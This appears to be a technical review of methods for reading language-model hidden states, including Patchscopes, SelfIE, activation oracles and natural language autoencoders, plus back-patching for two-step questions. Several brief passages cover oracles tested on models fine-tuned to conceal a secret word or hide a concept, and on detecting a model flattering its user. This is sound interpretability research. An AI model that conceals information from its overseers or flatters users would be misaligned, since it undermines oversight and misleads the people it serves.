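Some of the largest gaps reflect the probe's limits more than the contents of GPT-J's hidden states. A probe can choose only from answers in its training data, which is a serious handicap on a relation such as a company's CEO, where most subjects have different answers. It also had few examples to learn from. The currency task, for instance, had 83 source texts and 14 possible answers. The two methods were closer on relations such as the sport a person plays, where many subjects share an answer. Still, the Patchscope can be used on relations with too little data to train a probe. It reached 61.6% on the capital of a country, a relation left out of the 12 because the probe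 had too few examples and scored zero.

The Patchscope outperformed the probe in early layers and matched or outperformed it in middle layers. Nearly all the cases where it did worse were in late layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that late layers shift the hidden state toward predicting the next word of the source text, which makes the subject's attributes harder to extract.

### What the separate prompt rules out

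When a model continues with the original text, later layers can keep drawing on the words around the subject. Moving the hidden state to a separate prompt removes that context. The patched vector is then the only thing from the source text that can affect the output, so it must contain whatever information the model uses to identify the country as the United States. The vector may still include information that attention copied from earlier words before the researcher saved it.

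However, the vector might only identify the country, leaving the remaining layers to look up "New York City", since GPT-J could already produce every fact in the test. The early-layer results therefore show when a subject's state contains enough to retrieve its attributes, which may be before any layer has added those attributes to it.

Patching into late target layers could in principle show whether the state already contains the city or the target run looks it up. If the middle MLPs do the lookup, a model that receives the state after those layers is unlikely to name the city unless the state already contains it. Extraction worked best with early-to-middle target layers and less well with late ones, as we would expect if the target run does the lookup. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute the decline to the placeholder. By the time of a late patch, the early layers have already processed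 "x" as an ordinary letter, and the tokens generated afterwards can still draw on those early states. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

The same uncertainty affects studies that use Patchscopes to work out the order of a model's reasoning. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took questions that require chaining up to four facts and looked for the first layer from which a Patchscope could decode each entity in the chain. For four-fact questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer was decodable at the last token of the question from layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate entity was decodable at the subject only from layer 5.6.

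Liu and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't always work through the facts in order. This result held after they filtered out noisy descriptions from early layers. But an entity may be decodable at layer 4 partly because of the layers that run after the patch, so entities may become decodable in a different order from the one in which the model originally computed them.

### Reading a small model with a larger one

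The target model can be larger than the model under study. Ghandeharioun and colleagues copied states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, and from the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia into Pythia 12B. The models in each pair use vectors of different lengths, so they trained an affine mapping (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed vector) to convert the smaller model's states into vectors the larger model can use.

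When hidden states from a smaller model were patched into a larger one with the token identity prompt, the best combinations of layers recovered the original next-token prediction about 70% of the time for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia. Patching into an early layer of the larger model worked best. Using Vicuna 13B to describe entities from the hidden states of Vicuna 7B generally produced descriptions closer to Wikipedia, for both popular and rare entities. The Pythia pair didn't improve in the same way, because the larger Pythia model was worse than the smaller one at describing even its own states.

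Using a larger model to describe a smaller model's hidden state helps when the smaller model can't generate a clear description, but it makes facts harder to locate. If Vicuna 13B adds a detail that Vicuna 7B never learned, the description improves without revealing anything more about the smaller model. The description is then better evidence of which entity the hidden state identifies than of which attributes the state contains.

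### SelfIE and trained readers

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a very similar method, SelfIE, at about the same time. They put the hidden state in front of an instruction such as "Please repeat the previous message", so that the model treats the state as a message to repeat or summarize. In their main experiments with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, they wrote the same state into five placeholder positions at layer 3.

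SelfIE also includes a way to check which words of a description depend on the state. For each generated word, Chen and colleagues calculate

relevancy = P(word | prompt, earlier words, state) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

If the model writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the hidden state may contain only "Mount Everest", and the model may predict the rest from the words it has already written. In that case, "tourist" should have a relevancy close to zero, because the model would be about as likely to write it without the state. A high score shows that the word depends on the state, but the model may still have used its own weights to infer the word from the state.

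Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on descriptions of events in text-based games. The model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an object's condition, given only the hidden state at the object's last mention. It was right 60% to 80% of the time, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Smaller models did worse, mostly because they failed to choose either statement as instructed. This happened in 27% of cases with the 7-billion-parameter version, compared with 4% with the 70-billion-parameter version. When the smaller models did choose, they were about as accurate as the larger ones.

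The mapping function can matter even when the source and target models are the same. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]". They took the hidden state at layer 19, subtracted the average state across topics, and inserted the result into a prompt that elicits a description. They checked whether the description was closer to the right topic than to any other.

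| Mapping function | Right topic ranked first |
|---|---|
| Scaling only, without training | 1.3% |
| f(h) = αh + b, trained | 79.4% |
| f(h) = Wh + b, trained | 93.7% |

The test topics were not in the training data, and the language model stayed the same. In the second row, training sets only one scaling factor α and one vector b. Since b is the same for every topic, it can't supply the answer. It more likely shifts the states into a range the model can interpret. The 1.3% in the first row is therefore poor evidence that the states lacked information about the topic.

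Other researchers train the whole reading model. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about hidden states and found that more varied training tasks consistently improved the results. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that such a model could reconstruct the surrounding text from a state and use it to answer. A correct answer would then show that the state preserved the text, but not that the original model had worked out the answer.

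### Following a claim through the layers

A single hidden state may not be enough to follow a statement that involves several entities. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling LLMs*, therefore combined the states of several tokens. They asked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to judge claims such as "Charlemagne was crowned emperor on Christmas Day", using 1,000 general claims and 400 about climate change. For each layer l, they then calculated

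s(l) = Σ wᵢ h(i, l)

The weight wᵢ is 1 for the last token of each noun or verb in the claim and 0 for all other tokens. The researchers inserted the weighted sum at a placeholder in a new fact-checking prompt, before the first layer. Examples in the prompt led the model to write logical statements, such as AuthorOf(Hamlet, William Shakespeare).

The first three layers gave valid statements in only 40% of cases, and the output was often about fragments of words, such as a name like "Jackman" for "Bojack Horseman". Layer 4 gave valid statements in 75% of cases, often about related people or things. In layers 5 to 21, the statements became more detailed and closer to the claim. For "Empress Matilda moved to Germany as a child", the output gave her birthplace at layer 7, her place of death at layer 15 and her move to Germany at layer 18. From layer 27 onwards, more than 90% of the outputs were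 not valid statements.

For the Charlemagne claim, decoding layer 9 gave facts about Charlemagne, but decoding layer 14 gave facts about Charles V, while still connecting Christmas Day with the coronation. Bronzini and colleagues interpret this as the model confusing the two emperors when it first processed the claim. The confusion could also have arisen when the model read the combined vector, since adding states discards information about which token each part came from. The researchers had no independent record of what the states contained, so they could judge the decoded facts only by how relevant they seemed to the claim.

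## When can a Patchscope's description be trusted?

Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that a correct description may include facts that came from the layers after the patch. If a researcher copies a state that carries only the name "France" into the prompt "The capital of x is", in place of x, those layers can retrieve the capital, and the model answers "Paris". A state that already contained "Paris" would give the same answer.

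The source of a fact in a Patchscope's description can be unclear because two models are involved, even if they have the same weights. The inspected model produces the hidden state, and the describing model turns it into text. If both encode the capital of France, the answer "Paris" could come from either.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2025) tested Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains the describing model to answer questions about the hidden states of a whole prompt. They first checked whether the usual benchmark, which covers six relations such as a country's currency and an athlete's sport, requires hidden states at all. As a baseline, they gave the model only the original text and the question.

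| Model | Patchscope | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

Neither method beat the text-only baseline on average. The methods may still have read something from the states, but a good score on this benchmark doesn't show that they read more than the subject's name.

The hidden states preserve enough of the text to answer most of the questions. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct prompts from the hidden states at layer 15, then gave Llama only the reconstructed text. Llama answered about 64% of the questions correctly, the same as LIT. When the text was reconstructed from a single hidden state, it answered about 30%. The Patchscope scored 38% when an answer counted as correct if any target layer produced it, and about 10% with one fixed pair of layers.

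For a stricter test, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on biographies of invented people and passed its hidden states to a describing model without this training. In one version of the data, each person's attributes fitted the associations of the name. A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used attributes that were themselves made up. The table shows the results for country of origin:

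| Attributes | Patchscope | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 9% | 3% |
| Made up | 0% | 0% |

With made-up attributes, both methods scored zero on all six questions, although the inspected model had learned the answers. With shuffled attributes, the describing model's answers matched the names' associations better than they matched what the inspected model had learned.

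The zeros are only weak evidence that the information was missing from the vectors. The describing model had never seen the made-up words, so it would have had to spell them out from the vectors, and it could have failed at this even if the information was there. Success would have been strong evidence that the model was reading the vectors.

The reverse experiment gives a stronger reason to distrust the descriptions. When Li and colleagues trained both models on the made-up facts, the Patchscope averaged 35% and LIT 24%. When they trained only the describing model, the averages were 37% and 27%. Hidden states from a model that had never learned the facts were therefore just as useful, presumably because they still carried the names. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers in both conditions were probably lucky guesses.

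### Purple broccoli

A describing model can also override information from the context about a subject. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used source prompts such as "Here is a purple broccoli" and copied the state at "broccoli" into the question "The color of x is green or purple?" The model often answered "green", even though the state should contain "purple" because attention can carry that information to "broccoli".

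When the model strongly preferred one color for a noun, the share of answers that matched the context was 18.84% lower on average than when it had no clear preference. The difference ranged from 11.84% to 28.47% depending on the model. Training data seems to be part of the reason. In Llama 3.2 1B, the odds of a strong preference were about nine times higher for each standard deviation by which a noun's most common color outnumbered its second most common in a large text collection. But these counts alone predicted the preference only slightly better than chance.

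Their correction, BALOR, runs a second prompt that contains the word "broccoli" instead of a patched state. The logits from this run show what the model would answer without the context. BALOR then computes

corrected logit = (1 + α) × logit with the patched state − α × logit with the plain word

Suppose the patched run gives "green" a logit of 3 and "purple" 2, while the plain word gives them 4 and 0. With α = 1, the corrected logits are 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 for "green" and 2 × 2 − 0 = 4 for "purple", so the answer changes from "green" to "purple".

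| Model | Color answers matching the context, plain Patchscope | With BALOR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.1% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.1% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.4% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.2% | 73.5% |

The gains range from 12 to 33 percentage points. Each question offers two colors, so random answers would score 50%. All four models scored below 50% without the correction, and Llama 2 reached only about 50% with the correction.

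It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better reading of the patched state. If that state represents "broccoli" less distinctly than the written word does, the model's preference for green will be weaker. For example, logits of 2 for green and 1 for purple in the patched run become 0 and 2 after correction, so the answer is "purple" even if the state contains no color information. These tests would have missed this error because the right answer was always the less typical color. Repeating the test with "Here is a green broccoli" would reveal it.

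### Leaks, wording and weak signals

Some errors come from the patch itself. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues had Vicuna 13B describe the name "Paris Hilton", the descriptions went from rigatoni to Hilton Hotels to the socialite over the first six layers. From layer 7 on, the model instead described the letter "x", for example as a placeholder for a variable.

The later states probably still contained information about the person. As in the attribute tests with late target layers, the model could still draw on the unpatched early states at "x" when generating words. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination, and they suggest trying other placeholders or patching several tokens or layers at once.

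The wording of the target prompt affects some descriptions more than others. When the prompt asked LLaMA2 13B to repeat a token, five random sets of example tokens gave similar results, especially in the upper layers. Questions about attributes are more sensitive to wording. When Gong and colleagues replaced the choice between two colors with a few examples and a free answer, the share of answers matching the context fell from 23–48% to 5–18%. On questions about gender, one of their instructions to rely only on the context raised that share from 0% to 50% in Llama 3 8B but lowered it from 35% to 2% in Qwen3 4B.

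Vectors other than full hidden states can be even harder to describe. Jacobi and Niv (2025), in *Superscopes*, applied a Patchscope to the output a single MLP adds to the residual stream, and the descriptions were almost never meaningful. In their example, the hidden state at "Wales" gives a sensible description before the MLP output is added, and "British Princess" afterwards. The MLP output alone gives "Tesla, Car Company".

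Jacobi and Niv suspect that the features in these outputs are too weak for the model to interpret, so they multiply the vector by a factor α before patching it. The amplified output gives "Royalty Title of a Woman", which would explain the change from Wales to a princess. Amplifying may help because each layer rescales its input, and so adds an output of about the same size whether the patched vector is long or short. The later layers' outputs therefore soon outweigh a short vector.

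Too large an α distorts the result. Their software tries many values and automatically selects one using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Trying many values gives the model many chances to produce something plausible. The princess example would be stronger evidence if the same procedure didn't produce royal titles when applied to MLP outputs from unrelated prompts.

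A failed description is therefore weak evidence that information is absent. Attributes became harder to extract from the late source layers, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the attributes are still there but less accessible, and that a more flexible mapping function might recover them.

### Models trained to read hidden states

Training the describing model should reduce such failures. The general approach is called LatentQA, and its training data consist of hidden states paired with questions and answers about them. Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles on about a million examples. Some asked about a chatbot's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to predict the words before or after the given states. To avoid the problem of weak signals, they scale each vector v to the length of the placeholder's own state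 h and add the two:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

They then repeated the test with invented people and shuffled attributes, using their own version of the dataset. In the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with it, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had never learned these facts, and guessing a value of the right kind would rarely succeed because many values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people. The result is reasonable evidence that trained oracles can read some knowledge from hidden states, though they miss most of it. The inspected models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the same people correctly but were near chance on yes-or-no versions, so their knowledge may have been fragile.

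*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) found the earlier weakness again, using tasks in which the nearby text doesn't give away the answer. When asked what number a model was about to output, the oracle kept answering "10" or "12", even when the right answer was 138 or −8369. But it could detect a small "pirate" vector added to a model's hidden states before the model's text showed any change. The oracles evidently read some information from hidden states, but we can't tell from an answer's fluency whether they have done so.

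Part of the poor performance may come from how researchers score the answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" to any question. On a task of detecting whether a model was flattering its user, an oracle was only 50% accurate, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the cases well (0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Jakkli and colleagues got at most 0.60 with the same kind of measure on a similar task, so the default to "No" probably doesn't explain all of the poor performance. The number of hidden states also matters. The average grade for explaining why a model was about to change its mind rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when the oracle received the last 50 states instead of only the last one.

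Training an oracle on the model under study doesn't guarantee that it will read that model better. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compared oracles trained on an original model with oracles trained on versions fine-tuned to hide a concept such as "leaf" or "moon", and reports that the second group can become unable to detect particular concepts.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested four oracles on models trained to conceal a secret word and found that the oracles' stated confidence did not help identify errors. Scoring each word on a list of candidates worked best. Without such a list, the best guide was agreement among twenty sampled answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* found that requiring at least eight of ten samples to agree raised accuracy on a similar task from 46.6% to 94.3%, though only 19.4% of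 the items met this requirement. Agreement can catch random errors, but it cannot catch a bias that produces the same answer every time, such as a describing model's tendency to call broccoli green.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that checks descriptions against the hidden state. One model describes a state, and a second model rebuilds the state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt the state from both versions, and added the difference to the model's state. This changed the rhyme about half the time, which suggests that the description captured something the model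 was using.

The descriptions still contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the theme right but not the specifics, and that claims repeated across neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines four released autoencoders and reports that the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in their descriptions. In three autoencoders that Lek, Xia and colleagues trained themselves, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

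A description of factual knowledge can be unsupported by the source text but still match the state. For example, a description of the state at "Needle" might mention Seattle, which the state could contain even if the source text doesn't support it. Even so, accurate reconstruction can't guarantee true descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* started one autoencoder from entirely implausible statements. That autoencoder reconstructed states almost as well as the others, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The two models in an autoencoder can apparently learn to pass information through false sentences.

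### Separating reading from guessing

The simplest control is an input-only baseline, in which the describing model receives the text and the question but no hidden states. For a trained oracle, researchers should also run the oracle itself without hidden states, because training can change which questions it will answer. Jakkli and colleagues did this on three topics that Chinese models censor. The oracle detected censorship in five of nine cases with the hidden states and in seven of nine without them. This small sample provides no evidence that the hidden states helped. The conference abstract of this work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running the oracle without hidden states as a standard check.

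A stronger test uses invented facts that only the inspected model has learned. Random combinations of ordinary words work better than made-up words, because the describing model can produce the right answer but is unlikely to guess it by chance. For example, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model to place the Space Needle in Oslo, then pass its state at "Needle" to an unedited copy. An answer of "Oslo" would have to come from the state, while "Seattle" could come from the describing model's own knowledge. If only the describing model learns the invented facts, any score above chance measures how much that model adds by itself.

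Tests that use facts contradicted by the context, such as purple broccoli, need no fine-tuning. They should include both the typical and the unusual version, so that a method can't succeed by always avoiding the expected answer. A related control keeps the words at the inspected position the same and changes only what came before. Jakkli and colleagues compared complete puzzles with puzzles that lacked a necessary detail, using the same 54 short passages in both. In 53 of the 54 pairs, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing, even though the model had read different puzzles.

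For free-form descriptions, Lek and colleagues measure how much the right description helps compared with a closely related wrong one:

separation = log [ p(right answer | matching description) / p(right answer | description of a similar text) ]

If the text is "Alice lent Bob a book", the similar text could be "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question is who lent the book. A description that mentions only that a book was lent scores zero, because it fits both texts equally well.

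Facts from a model's original training are the hardest to control for, because a describing model with the same weights also stores them. Li and colleagues suggest using questions that the two models answer differently, or events recent enough that only the inspected model was trained on them. This requires a describing model that has different knowledge but can still read the inspected model's states. In their own tests, a describing model from another family mostly couldn't read them. LIT averaged about 64% when Llama described its own states, but only about 8% when Ministral described them.

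## What happens when a hidden state is moved to an earlier layer?

Completing the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" takes two facts: (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). John Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but doesn't appear in the prompt. The model has to work out the bridge entity before it can use the second fact.

Models often fail such two-step questions even when they have both facts. Serval (2026), in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, reports that SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was right 96% of the time when counting forward from a weekday once, but only 36% when doing so twice (guessing gives 14%). *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat guessing on a two-step question about birth years,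 although the prompt contained all the necessary information.

The order of the layers could explain this. In "The spouse of John Lennon is", the name is in the text, so the model can start adding facts about Lennon in its first layers. In the two-step question, the model might identify Lennon only at layer 10. If the weights that supply his spouse are in layers 5 to 9, the hidden state has already passed them and can't go back. A model that writes out its reasoning avoids this problem, because once it has written "John Lennon", the name goes through all the layers.

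### Finding the bridge entity

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on six models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families. They built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

A model can sometimes answer without the bridge entity, for example by associating "Imagine" directly with Yoko Ono. The researchers therefore removed every question that a model still answered correctly when they left out "Imagine" or "the performer of". This left 70,334 to 74,056 questions per model. The filter does not catch direct associations that depend on the whole prompt.

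They then compared questions that each model answered correctly (172 to 656, depending on the model) with questions that it failed despite completing both single facts correctly (202 to 595).

To look for the bridge entity, they applied a Patchscope to the state at "Imagine", the last token of the first step. They tried every combination of source and target layers, generated three descriptions for each, and checked whether any named the bridge entity, in this example John Lennon. At least one did for 41% to 78% of questions, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. The bridge entity usually became decodable in early layers. At "is", the last token of the prompt, the final answer became decodable in the middle or upper layers.

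For failed questions, the bridge entity appeared later on average in four of the six models. The delay was 3 layers in LLaMA 3 8B but only 0.2 in LLaMA 2 7B. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier. These averages exclude questions for which the Patchscope didn't find the bridge entity.

Biran and colleagues also looked for the layers where information from "Imagine" reaches the end of the prompt. They blocked attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and also decoded the last token in two ways. In five of the six models, the information moved at earlier layers for failed questions than for correctly answered ones, as if it left before the first step was complete. But some of this difference could come from the blocking test, which counted any change in the text for failed questions but required correct answers to become wrong.

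### Back-patching

If the first step finishes too late, sending its result back to earlier layers should help. Biran and colleagues call this back-patching, and it has three steps:

1. Run the prompt and save the hidden state at one token after layer l.
2. Run the same prompt again and write the saved state over the one at the same token after an earlier layer l′.
3. Let the model continue from there and generate an answer.

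In the notation for patches, this is

h(P, i, l′) ← h(P, i, l), with l′ < l

If l is 20 and l′ is 5, the state passes through layers 6 to 20 a second time. This adds computation at that token without new weights or training. The researchers did this separately at "Imagine" and at "is", and counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers gave the right answer.

| Model | Layers | First layer with bridge entity, correct / failed questions | Failed questions corrected at "Imagine" | Failed questions corrected at "is" |
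|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failed questions. Biran and colleagues conclude that the second step often begins in layers that lack the necessary knowledge, and that earlier layers can supply it. But the models with the largest delays don't have notably higher success rates. Pythia 6.9B has the highest rate, although the bridge entity appeared no later for the questions it failed than for those it answered correctly.

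They also report that back-patching kept all the correct answers correct. Their scoring rule counts an answer as correct if at least one pair of layers leaves it intact, so other pairs could still have made it wrong. They don't propose back-patching as a practical method, since only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which ones. To improve answers in practice, they recommend having the model write out its reasoning.

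### An earlier correction experiment

Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already used patching to correct Vicuna 13B's answers to two-step questions. They generated 1,104 questions and kept the 46 for which the model could supply both facts. One was "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", with Microsoft as the bridge entity.

Patchscopes split the question in two and processed "the company that created Visual Basic Script" separately. The state at that phrase's last token, which should identify Microsoft, then replaced the state at "of" in "The current CEO of". Unlike back-patching, this moves the state to a different position, and the researcher has to know where the first step of the question begins and ends.

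Vicuna answered 19.57% of the questions correctly unaided, 35.71% when the prompt began with "Let's think step by step", and 50% with patching. As in the later work, patching counted as successful if any pair of layers produced the right answer. The comparison also disadvantages step-by-step prompting because the model could write only 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. No whole number of correct answers out of 46 gives 35.71%, so the researchers may have scored that condition on a different number of questions. They present the experiment as a proof of concept, not as a competitor to step-by-step prompting.

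Still, the experiment supports one part of the explanation that Biran and colleagues later gave, by showing that in at least some cases a model can carry out the second step from a hidden state that stands in for the bridge entity's name. The model computed the patched state without access to the words "current CEO", so the state could not depend on which fact about Microsoft the question asked for. Patching worked best at target layers 6 to 16 of 40. It worked less well at later layers, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute to the model having already processed "CEO" and copied the result onwards.

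### Too late, or too weak?

Liu and colleagues, who doubt that models always work through the facts in order, explain the failures differently. In their account, the words of a question can make the final answer more likely directly, while the model is also working out the bridge entity. The two routes add up:

P(answer) ≈ P(stepwise) × P(bridge) × P(answer given bridge) + P(direct) × P(answer given direct route) + other routes

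A model then fails when it recalls the later facts too weakly in the early layers, or when attention in the upper layers doesn't select the answer strongly enough. They suggest that back-patching helps by giving the early layers a state that makes the answer easier to recall, but they did not run back-patching themselves.

Their main evidence is layer-order inversion, in which the final answer is decodable at the end of the question from an earlier layer than the first bridge entity is at the subject. They counted how often this happened in Llama 3 8B, using questions that the model answered correctly and for which both entities were decodable:

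| Facts in the question | Questions | Answer decodable first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with a strict sequence in every question, but the averages are less clear. For two-fact questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity still came first by about five layers, much as Biran and colleagues found. For four-fact questions, the answer came first by 1.4 layers, but this lead shrank to 0.2 after one method of filtering out noisy descriptions. In GPT-J, the other model tested, the answer to four-fact questions came on average about four layers after the first bridge entity.

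Liu and colleagues also note that a Patchscope's output for an early layer can contain a common entity, such as a country, by chance. Taking the first layer with a match makes this worse.

A second test measured how much the answer depended on each state by writing corrupted states into clean runs and recording the drop in the answer's probability. In GPT-J, corrupting early-layer states at the end of the question caused a larger drop than corrupting them at the subject, and the drop grew with the number of facts. This fits a direct route from the question's wording to the answer. In Llama 3 8B, the subject mattered much more, so the direct route may be important mainly in weaker models.

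Back-patching would succeed under either account, so its success doesn't help us choose between them. The layers at which it succeeds are more informative. In LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching at "Imagine" worked best with states from the lower layers. Biran and colleagues explain that this gives the model a better chance of completing the first step. In effect, the model retries a step that went badly the first time, which is close to weak recall.

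States from the upper layers worked best at "is". A Patchscope could decode the answer at that position for 33% to 65% of failed questions, so it is often already present in some form. Back-patching may therefore strengthen an answer that the model has already computed but not selected. This evidence fits Liu and colleagues' account at least as well as the original one.

A better test would change the bridge entity but keep the wording of the question the same. Replacing Lennon with another musician inside the hidden state should change the answer to that musician's spouse if the model uses the bridge entity, and should have no effect if the answer comes directly from the wording.

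### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) ran this kind of test on Gemma-3-4B, using prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answered 25 of 46 questions about the capital of an American city's state, and 30 of 51 about the capital of a city's country. Most of its wrong answers named the state or country instead of its capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa.

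They read the hidden states with the logit lens and with a Jacobian lens, which also accounts for how a change at one layer typically affects the output. With the Jacobian lens, the name of the city's state was among the top five words at the city's token from about layer 7 of 34. At the last token of the Dallas prompt, "Texas" appeared at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26.

To replace "Texas" with "California", they changed only the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction for each word:

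h′ = h − (h · d_old) d_old + s |h · d_old| d_new

The vectors d_old and d_new are the directions for the two words, and s sets the strength of the change. When the change was made at the city's token, the model answered with the new state's capital for 92% of 40 pairs of American cities. For countries, the figure was 98%. In the Dallas example, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, although the prompt still contained "Dallas".

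The model therefore uses the bridge entity in these questions, as the stepwise account predicts. The result for countries also shows that the model doesn't necessarily skip the bridge entity when the answer becomes readable as early as that entity does. In 77% of those questions, the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country did, as it might if the model had memorized a shortcut from city to capital. But replacing the country at the city's token almost always changed the answer.

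At the last token, the same replacement rarely worked. It produced the new capital for at most 8% of pairs in the American questions and 22% in the others, although the lens could decode the state or country there. In the Dallas example, the model answered "California" rather than the state's capital.

There are two possible reasons. The model may have already used "Texas" to find the capital, so the copy at the last token no longer matters, or the remaining layers may be unable to find a capital from a state's name, as Biran and colleagues would expect. Copying the whole last-token state from a prompt about another city did change the answer from layer 25 onwards, so the information at that position that determines the answer is something other than "Texas".

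Zahedi and colleagues tested one model with one prompt format and edited only questions the model answered correctly. The results support a stepwise process when the model succeeds, but they can't show why the model fails on other questions.

### What later layers learn

Failures are easier to study in small models trained from scratch, because the researcher controls which facts appear in which form. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-step questions. They kept 5% of the facts out of the two-step questions, so the model saw these facts only on their own.

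The model learned to answer new two-step questions, including some whose first fact had never been part of a two-step question. But it failed when the second fact had never been part of one. The bridge entity, which links the two facts, did not cause the failure. The model had formed a state for it by layer 5, and replacing that state with one for the same entity from a different fact eventually left the answer unchanged.

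The researchers trace the failure to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the model processes a fact by itself, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it to the output, so the upper layers never learn to look up the fact from a hidden state that represents the bridge entity. When the researchers trained the upper layers on the same single facts, presented as hidden states instead of tokens, the model did much better on the questions it had failed.

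This supports a version of the "too late" account in which timing matters because of what the later layers learned in training. It also suggests a limit to back-patching. In the ordinary model, the state for a bridge entity at layer 5 had almost no similarity to the state for the same entity's name at layer 1 (cosine similarity −0.003). An early layer that receives such a state gets the right entity, but in a form unlike its usual input.

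Zhang and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using the same weights for the lower four and upper four layers, so that every state passes through the same layers twice. The similarity rose to 0.81. Accuracy reached 97% when only the second fact was new to two-step questions and 84% when both facts were. On questions written in ordinary language, accuracy was 79% and 66%, respectively.

*DiscoLoop* (2026) also found that looping helps, but its model's accuracy was far from perfect, especially on facts outside the two-step training questions. The model was trained on only 10,000 two-step examples, which may explain some of the difference. *Back Attention* (2025) similarly adds a trained component that gives lower layers access to the states of higher ones. These methods train the model to use the returned states, while back-patching inserts them into a model without that training.

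### Recognizing a picture too late

Replacing a name with a picture can turn a question that needs only one fact into a two-step question, because the model first has to recognize what the picture shows. Venhoff and colleagues compared the two versions in 14 models, counting only pictures that the model could identify. Eleven did worse with pictures. LLaVA-1.5-13B, for example, answered 28% of the questions correctly, compared with 44% for the text model it was built on.

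They then trained linear probes to identify the pictured object from the hidden states at each layer. In the three LLaVA models they examined closely, the probes did poorly until the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy with pictures, the probes did well from the first layers. The models with the delay also had the large drop in accuracy, which is clearer evidence of a link between the two than Biran and colleagues found for text.

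Back-patching helped the LLaVA models only a little. Venhoff and colleagues copied the hidden states at the image tokens 5 or 14 layers earlier, depending on the model, which corrected 13% of the failed questions on average. Copying in early MLP outputs from the text model worked better, even at random positions.

The 13% comes from using one fixed range of layers for each model instead of searching for the best pair for each question, so it isn't directly comparable with the 32% to 66% for text. The form of the states may also matter. The vectors that the LLaVA models receive from an image have almost no similarity to word embeddings, so the early layers may be unable to use image states even after later layers have processed them.

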